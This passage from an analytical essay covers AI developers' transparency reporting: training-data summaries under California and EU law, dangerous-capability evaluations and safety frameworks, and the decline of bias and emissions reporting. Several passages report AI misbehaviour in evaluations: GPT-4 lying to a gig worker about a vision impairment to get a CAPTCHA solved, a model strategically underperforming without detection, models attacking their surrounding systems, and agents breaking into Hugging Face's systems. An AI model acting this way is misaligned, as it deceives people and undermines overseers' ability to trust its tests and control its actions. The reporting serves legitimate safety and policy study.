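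Competition is a less complete explanation for secrecy about training data. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, even though they had released their flagship models for anyone to download, which reveals the size and architecture. They could still have wanted to keep a good data recipe from rivals, but listing data sources also carries a legal risk that disclosing a parameter count doesn't.

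Disclosing training data can expose a company to lawsuits. In February 2023, Meta listed the sources for its first Llama model, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued Meta, citing that list in their complaint. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the suit, so the suit may not have caused the change, but any company's lawyers could see the legal risk of publishing such a list. These cases can be expensive, and Anthropic settled one over books for $1.5 billion in 2025.

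Authors first sued OpenAI over its language models in June 2023, three months after the GPT-4 report. Lawsuits therefore probably reinforced secrecy that had begun for other reasons, although OpenAI may have expected to be sued. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that developers became secretive both to gain an advantage and to "skirt liability". That fits the timing, but the three advocate disclosure and inferred these motives without evidence from inside the companies.

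Privacy justifies withholding the training data themselves, since scraped pages and users' chats contain personal information, but it does little to justify withholding the names of datasets or the total number of tokens. GPT-2's list of domains contained no information about individuals, and OpenAI did not mention privacy when it explained why it withheld details about GPT-4.

Misuse is more plausible as a reason to keep training methods secret, because a detailed description of them could help someone build a similar model without safeguards. This concern hardly applies to a list of websites. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of the largest GPT-2 model because it was worried about misuse, but it still described the model's architecture and where the data came from.

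### What open developers still publish

A developer can release a model's weights (its trained parameters) and disclose almost nothing about the training data. Fewer developers release the weights and also document the data. They include the Swiss National AI Initiative, which built Apertus, and Hugging Face, which built SmolLM3.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues graded the training-data summaries of five models against 242 criteria. Apertus scored 93% and SmolLM3 83% for transparency, which covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. Microsoft's Phi-4, whose weights are also public, scored 33%. Its summary was missing sections, and Microsoft answered one question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

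These developers have an easier task in one respect. Blankvoort and colleagues marked the usefulness of the web crawling section as not applicable for Apertus and SmolLM3, which suggests that both models were trained on datasets that others had crawled. Their developers could simply name those datasets. Small teams' success shows that the paperwork is manageable, but a company with its own crawler and a pending lawsuit might still lose something by being equally open.

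### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, enacted in September 2024, has since 1 January 2026 required developers of generative AI systems for public use in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. One aim was to let consumers compare competing systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025).

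The law lists 12 subjects:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, in general ranges, and their types
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the data include personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data
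- when it collected the data and when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, which a program generates

The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2025) pointed out that it may also apply to businesses that adapt a large developer's model, because retraining and fine-tuning can count as substantial modification. The law exempts some systems, such as those built only for security or for flying aircraft.

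The wording gives developers a lot of discretion. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law does not define "high-level" and has neither a protection for trade secrets nor its own compliance mechanism. A developer can answer the copyright question truthfully by stating that its data include copyrighted works. That is true of almost any large collection of web pages, and it would not show an author whether a particular book was included.

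OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted documents by the deadline, while xAI sued to have the law declared unconstitutional, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI's document is a short summary that touches on each of the 12 subjects, as Goodwin (2026) described it, and Anthropic's is more structured. Both companies gave broad descriptions and omitted details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). A consumer could confirm from the documents that both companies had answered the questions, but would struggle to use them to choose between the companies' products.

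### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of all general-purpose models, including free ones, to publish a summary of each model's training content. The duty has applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

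The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a template that providers must use, and the detail required depends on the source of the data. Providers must name large public datasets but can say much less about licensed data, because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about the use. The Commission does not ask for the exact mixture of sources, such as the percentages in the GPT-3 table.

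Providers report the amount of text in one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers both GPT-2 and GPT-3. Maynard compared 11 summaries in a blog post and found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters were all in the top band.

The question about crawled websites matters most to publishers. In a footnote, the Commission refers to a list of the domains in the top 10% by amount of content scraped. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. In the main text, however, the Commission asks for a summary of that list in "summarised narrative form". In its *General FAQ*, it tells rightsholders that they will receive a list. It also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

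### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated the day before the model's European release. The table summarizes its main answers.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | The top band for text, images, audio and video |
| Languages | Many, with "strong English coverage" |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
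| Licences from rightsholders | "Other", with a note on broad partnerships that may include access to archives |
| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Types of site, such as research repositories and legal resources |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |

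Some of this is useful, since website owners can block the crawler by name and ChatGPT users learn that their conversations may become training data. OpenAI also covers synthetic data, which nobody needed to do for GPT-2. But it names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and does not specify which of the many dated releases it used. The crawling period begins more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so someone else must have crawled some of these pages, which OpenAI doesn't explain.

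The clearest loss of information is in OpenAI's answer on domains. OpenAI published 1,000 domain names in 2019, though no law required it, but named none under a law whose stated aims include helping rightsholders. It can cite the Commission's request for a narrative, but publishers can't tell from a description such as "general-interest sites" whether to make a claim.

Other large developers gave similar answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes domains only by type of site and by endings such as .com and .org. It identifies the models that generated its synthetic data by type instead of name, but it does disclose that some of the training text came from "acquired physical texts".

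### Whether the European rule is working

The threat of fines appears to have led to more summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty to publish one had applied for five months. By 7 August, days after fines became possible, they and their colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A later version of the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently lack one. In late August, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

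The rule has been less successful at producing detail. In August, the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled and none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. This is some of the better evidence for the copyright explanation, because providers withheld the information that a rightsholder would most want. That information could also be commercially valuable, so the two motives are hard to separate. In the tracker, the lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It gave most of Anthropic's models a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

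The grades measure how well a provider completed the form, so a company that trains only on licensed data can score well while disclosing little, as Bria AI did with its image model. The grades also depend on how much weight the lab chose to give each question.

Neither law restores the minimum disclosure that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, which was how the training data are distributed across groups. The Commission wrote that the general characteristics of the data could help companies that build on a model judge the data's diversity and prevent discrimination. But apart from a question about languages, its template lets providers decide which characteristics are relevant. OpenAI wrote that it aims for "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage" in its data, which would not help the maker of a hiring tool find out whose writing was rare in the data. The Polish project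 SpeakLeash was more specific about its Bielik model, noting in an optional field that the training data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

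## Dangerous-capability reporting

As developers disclosed less about how they built their models, they published more about the harm those models could help people cause. The 2019 template included a prompt about possible harms, but developers could answer it without running any tests, and their answers didn't commit them to any action. In 2023 and 2024, developers added tests for these harms and promised to act on the results.

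### From the GPT-4 test to the Seoul commitments

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The model failed at the overall task, though in one exercise it told a gig worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. ARC tested early versions of the model and could not train them further for the task. The version OpenAI released, which ARC did not test, was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

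In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed making such tests a routine part of developing and releasing models. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, came from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes. They distinguished a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its tendency to use that ability. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities included carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems.

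Shevlane and colleagues suggested a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals itself. Under this rule the developer's intentions hardly matter, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had built their model card around intended use. Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect decisions about training, release and security. They also warned that tests could miss dangers and that people might trust the tests too much.

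Two months later, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly publish them. The commitments helped establish dangerous-capability reporting, and they also called for a discussion of fairness and bias, an older subject of model reporting.

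Three developers then published safety frameworks.

| Developer | First version | Levels | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories | Catastrophic misuse, autonomy |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Low, medium, high and critical | Cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research |

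None of the three set a level at which unequal performance between groups of people would require stronger safeguards.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), they also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training.

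Twelve companies went on to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a promise. The low scores reflect a demanding comparison with industries that have managed risk for decades. The study assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

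### The chain from threat to release

A dangerous-capability finding is one step in a longer argument. The table sets out the argument for two models released in September 2026.

| Step | Claude Opus 5.5, chemistry and biology | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Someone uses the model to help make a weapon | Someone uses the model for a major attack, or the model attacks without authorisation |
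| Threshold | CB-1 for known weapons, CB-2 for novel ones | Critical, the higher of two levels |
| Tests | A set of evaluations, compared with Mythos 5.1 | Benchmarks and assessments by experts |
| Finding | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Critical reached |
| Safeguards | The expanded biological safeguards used for Fable 5.1 | Trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release decision | General release | General release, with advanced cyber functions restricted |
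| Published text | A system card, which also refers to a risk report | Two advance statements and a system card |

A useful threat scenario specifies the kind of attacker and weapon, and the help the attacker would need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a small group with undergraduate science training and modest funds, held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill. The scenario determines what to test. If practical skill is the obstacle, a model that gives expert advice on laboratory work is more worrying than one that can recite a textbook.

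OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical threshold, and a model reaches it by meeting either one. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

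Earlier in 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that the old description covered models that could significantly help people make novel weapons, while the new one covers only models that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He considered the new threshold strictly harder to reach and complained that the system card called the change a clarification. Anthropic's August risk report is more candid, listing an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes. The narrower definition may be easier to test than "significantly help". But Anthropic uses the new wording to justify its finding on Opus 5.5, so readers can't tell whether the finding would have been the same under the old wording.

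### Tests and human trials

Most of the tests are sets of questions or tasks, which are easy to repeat but give only indirect evidence of what a person could achieve with the model. A human uplift trial measures this more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 models. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In groups this small, one or two unusually skilled people can shift the average, and a good plan is still far from a weapon. Even so, the institute's July 2025 comparison listed no such trial for six other developers.

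Delaney and colleagues describe a 2026 trial of Mythos Preview in which Anthropic included one group that used the older Opus 4.6 and another that had no AI help. The Opus 4.6 group helps separate the effect of the new model from that of AI in general.

Anthropic removed the safeguards in both trials because a model's refusals can hide what it can do, and someone might later get around those refusals. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and testers who do it badly underestimate the danger.

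Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen test material in training, so it built another set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found more unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

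### Why one finding is easier to support than the other

To place Astra at the Critical level, OpenAI had to show that it had a dangerous capability, and working attacks on well-defended software are strong evidence of one. The evidence doesn't fully match the threshold, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and the expert assessments OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. But if OpenAI was wrong to place Astra at that level, the mistake led to more caution than necessary.

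Showing that Opus 5.5 cannot do something is harder than showing that it can. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, the testers may have elicited it badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. The last explanation is now plausible because OpenAI found that Astra could underperform strategically without detection, although in tests where the company had pushed it to evade monitoring.

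Anthropic supports its CB-2 finding mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the evaluations, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model. These weaknesses limit how far the model could replace scarce experts. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the finding for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reached with some uncertainty. If Anthropic relies on a series of such comparisons, models could also pass the threshold gradually and unnoticed, unless someone regularly tests the latest model against the threshold itself.

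The CB-1 finding needs less proof. Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as having this capability and applies the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach at first with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it made the firm designation on 1 September. Acting on a suspicion is sensible when waiting for proof could cause severe harm.

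### Safeguards and the decision to release

A developer can still sell a model that has reached a threshold if it judges the model's safeguards to be strong enough. OpenAI required safeguards against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. Astra could take such actions inside the company, so the safeguards had to cover development too. After agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and it did not restart a larger training run until 28 August.

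In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it does explain why OpenAI's card also includes a stricter test, which the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. The refusal rate also leaves out classifiers and monitoring, which may stop some attempts that get past the model.

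For the second danger, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

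The word "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold here. This gap is common. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a definition, a reader can see that one model is safer than another but can't tell whether it is safe enough by the developer's own standard.

Safeguards can also change after a model's release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August because they stopped too much legitimate work. Fable 5 still refused dual-use work such as virology. The change may have been justified, but anyone relying on the June card would have had outdated information about the product's behavior.

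### What the reader has to decide

Someone reading the smile detector's card could look at the error rates and choose a different model. A reader who thinks Astra's safeguards are too weak cannot avoid the risk that way, because the victims of a cyberattack may not be OpenAI's customers. OpenAI also published the card on the day it began the release, so it was asking readers to accept a decision it had already made. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help readers make their own decisions.

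Choosing a model and judging whether its release is safe require different evidence. Someone choosing a model can often make up for a poor card by testing the model on their own data. Members of the public can't repeat a weapons trial on a version of Claude without safeguards, and it would be dangerous if they could. They have to judge whether the developer's reasoning is coherent and whether anyone independent has checked it. The developer profits from a release, so it has an interest in concluding that the release is safe.

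Dangerous-capability reporting is somewhat useful to customers, mainly because it explains what a product will refuse to do. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and that organisations whose biological research is affected by the safeguards can apply for verification.

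Some of the 2019 metrics would also help customers. Anthropic has temporarily set its cyber safeguards for Opus 5.5 with a wider margin against misuse while it works to reduce false positives. Moving a smile detector's decision threshold involves the same trade-off between missed cases and false positives. A security firm would want to know how often the classifier blocks legitimate work like its own.

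### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) so that outsiders could better judge claims about dangerous capabilities. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, leaving out human trials and red teaming.

| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
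|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat scenario, the scores that would raise or remove concern, a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, the methods used to get its best performance |
| Model performance | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs |
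| Baseline | How well people did on the test, and who they were |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, any notable disagreements |

A report earns a full point, half a point or no points on each criterion. The score measures reporting quality, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

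*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped develop STREAM. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The three companies were among the more open AI companies, and their safety teams had a chance to dispute the scores.

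OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test with one correct choice per question, which suggests no progress. When the test's creators later required models to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have hidden a real increase in ability. OpenAI could not have followed the creators' recommended method because they published it after the o3 report.

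Seven of the criteria were not met by any report. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed the conclusion. The last of these is probably the most important for a finding like the one on CB-2, because readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold without knowing what would have counted as reaching it. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time, so their scores are a poor guide to 2026 cards.

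Developers have reasons to withhold some details. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes in its *Issue Brief* to publish key findings and study limitations, share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and keep specific model vulnerabilities private. STREAM's system of outside statements is a reasonable compromise, provided that the outsiders see enough to form a judgment. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

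### Separate risk reports

Some of this material is now moving from system cards into separate risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and added links to it in an already public system card. The same month, Anthropic adopted a revised safety framework that made risk reports a regular publication. According to *Section 2*, part of a third party's notes on the Mythos Preview card, a risk report covers all of Anthropic's models, while a system card covers a new one. If the new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous risk report.

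The main reason for the separation is that a system card normally appears when a model is released, but some risks begin earlier. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Internal models may have access to the company's code and security systems, and some may never be released. Delaney and colleagues recommend a report whenever a company begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They suggest organising the evidence by means (what the model could do), motive (whether it shows signs of a tendency to do it) and opportunity (what its permissions and the company's monitoring would allow). New laws also call for reports on internal use.

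The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report runs to more than 65 pages, which is longer than the whole alignment chapter of the Fable 5.1 card. It discusses unreleased models and lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, by contrast, covers the overall alignment risk in one sentence.

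A shared report saves Anthropic from repeating the same argument in every card, and it can cover models that have no card. But readers now have to combine documents with different dates, and a card may rely on an argument written before its model was finished. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, because McCaslin and colleagues feared that important details would get lost. Separate reports also make it harder to measure changes in emphasis by counting pages. If Anthropic moved half of its risk analysis into a separate report, the share of its system card devoted to bias would rise even if the company ran no additional bias tests.

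## How far social-impact reporting fell, and why

Scoring what developers reported is a better way than counting pages to find out whether they now report less on bias and other social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored what developers published, such as model cards, technical reports and blog posts, when they released 186 general-purpose models between 2018 and September 2025. The paper's 2026 version compared these release reports with 183 later sources, including academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models). Outsiders wrote 152 of these sources and developers wrote 13. In the other 18, a developer tested its own model alongside its competitors' models.

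### How the scoring worked

Reuel and colleagues looked for seven subjects:

- bias, such as stereotypes in what a model writes or draws
- sensitive content, such as hate speech or culturally offensive images
- disparate performance, meaning worse results for some groups, languages or accents
- environmental cost, such as energy use and carbon emissions
- privacy, including whether a model repeats personal data from its training text
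- financial cost, such as spending on hardware and staff
- data and moderation labour, meaning the conditions of people who label data or screen harmful content

A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation, and 1 if it made only a vague remark, such as a warning that the model may be biased. It scored 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if a reader could understand the test and its limits. For the two cost subjects, technical details such as hardware type and running time earned a 1 because outsiders could use them to estimate the cost, so a report could score on environmental cost without mentioning the environment.

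Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time. The scores measure how much detail a developer gave about a test, not how good the test was. A stereotype test that a model passed by refusing to answer could still get a 3 if the developer described it in detail.

### Developers compared with outsiders

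Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 out of 3, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method. Reuel and colleagues gave a release report 0 for every subject it left out, but they seem to have scored outside studies only on the subjects those studies covered. A study of bias, for example, would not lose points for leaving out carbon emissions. Release reports covered about a third of the possible subjects, and the paper's figures imply that they averaged about 1.7 on those. When only covered subjects are counted, outsiders' evaluations were still more detailed, but by about one point instead of two.

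The 0.77 also seems to include evaluations that developers published after release, since the release reports alone average about 0.56. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it. Late results can help researchers, but many customers will already have chosen a model by then.

### The scores over time

The table gives the release reports' average scores for bias and environmental impact in each quarter from 2022 on. The dataset has only ten earlier models, which averaged 1.2 on both.

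| Quarter | Models | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2022, second | 5 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2022, fourth | 7 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| 2023, first | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2023, second | 11 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2023, fourth | 11 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 2024, second | 15 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
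| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 2024, fourth | 19 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

Most quarters have so few models that one or two thorough reports can move the average a lot. The bias score more than tripled in the third quarter of 2025, to its highest level since early 2023. But only 11 models came out that quarter, and four reports with full marks would have been enough to cause the increase. Scores for sensitive content and privacy also rose, while the environmental score fell further.

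Yearly averages are steadier. These weight each quarter by its number of models, and 2025 runs only to September.

| Subject | Release reports that cover it | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Disparate performance | 35% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
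| Bias | 33% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Bias reporting fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024 and then stayed level. Environmental reporting fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2023, held steady in 2024 and then fell again. Reuel and colleagues date the environmental decline from the third quarter of 2023, but the averages fit that date poorly, because three of the next five quarters had higher scores.

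Disparate performance is the subject closest to the group results in the 2019 template, and its score was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023. Tests in several languages may account for much of this. EuroLLM, a multilingual European model, got full marks for disparate performance and 0 for bias.

The mix of developers also changed. American developers averaged 1.09 on bias and Chinese developers averaged 0.25. The quarterly average would therefore fall from about 1.1 to about 0.7 if the models went from all American to half American and half Chinese, even if no developer changed how it reported.

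### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Following one developer over time avoids this problem. Meta reported in detail on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for the newest model in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. This is the best evidence in the paper that some developers really did report less, though each had only 8 to 15 releases in the dataset.

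The declines varied by subject. Meta averaged 2.75 on environmental cost, far above any other large company. Anthropic scored 0 there for all nine of its releases, so its score could not fall.

The study measured the decline in social-impact reporting, but it cannot show whether tests for dangerous capabilities replaced the missing material. Reuel and colleagues read joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute but left them out of the scores because they mostly concerned subjects such as biosecurity.

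### Emissions

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025, confirmed that environmental reporting declined after 2022. Until 2018, no developer published a model's energy use or emissions. The share of models with published figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply. By early 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders even to estimate them.

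Luccioni and colleagues suggest that the commercial success of ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, encouraged companies to keep their models proprietary. This fits the quarterly scores, in which the environmental average had already halved by early 2023. It also fits the statistical model of Reuel and colleagues, in which academic and non-profit developers had roughly four times companies' odds of a higher environmental score. Energy use can help a competitor estimate how much computing power went into a model, so a company that keeps its computing power secret has a reason to withhold its energy use too.

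The decline means people know less about the products they use. In May 2025, only one of the 20 most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, had published emissions figures. Models with no usable environmental information handled 84% of the text. Among models with published figures, the energy needed for the main training run varies widely, from 0.8 to 3,500 megawatt-hours.

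Without official figures, journalists repeat weak estimates. A widely quoted estimate that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours started with a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who said an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then took the energy figure for a search that Google had published in 2009 and multiplied it by ten. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the 3 watt-hour estimate or the comparison with a search.

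Emissions reporting is just as rare among smaller models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found an emissions entry for only 2,422 of more than two million repositories on Hugging Face, or about 0.1%. In 2022, Liang and colleagues counted 639 environmental sections, which amounted to about 0.9% of repositories. The two studies used different methods, so the shares are not strictly comparable, but the number of models with emissions data seems to have grown much more slowly than the total number of models.

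Wan and colleagues reported that 10 of the 13 major developers in the 2025 transparency index disclosed none of the key environmental information.

### Data labour

Developers never wrote much about the people who label training data and screen harmful content. Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered this work. Wan and colleagues ask companies how they pay these workers, where the workers live and what protections they have.

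Outsiders can't fill this gap by testing the model, because its answers can reveal stereotypes but not what a contractor in another country earned. Reuel and colleagues found 1,388 outside results on sensitive content and 465 on bias, but none on labour. Journalists and unions can interview the workers, though they would still need the company's records to know how typical those accounts were.

### The interviews

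In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why developers report so little. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society group. The researchers found them through professional contacts and did not publish their names. Because the interviewers showed charts of the results before asking for explanations, the answers don't independently confirm the decline, but they are some of the few available from people who do this work.

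### Tests for general-purpose models

One possible explanation is that the old tests stopped working once a model had many uses. A university researcher described bias as "very contextual" and thought there were no evaluations for it. A company employee called designing new ones "incredibly time consuming". This probably helps explain why developers moved from error rates for groups of people to general benchmarks such as BBQ.

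The models' generality is less convincing as an explanation for the decline, because all 186 models were general-purpose, including the early ones that did well. The only model from the second quarter of 2020, presumably GPT-3, received the top score for bias reporting, as did both models from the last quarter of 2021. Models have since gained more uses, so the old tests may cover a smaller share of them. But this would not affect environmental reporting, since the energy needed to train a model does not depend on how customers later use it.

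### Safety frameworks and government commitments

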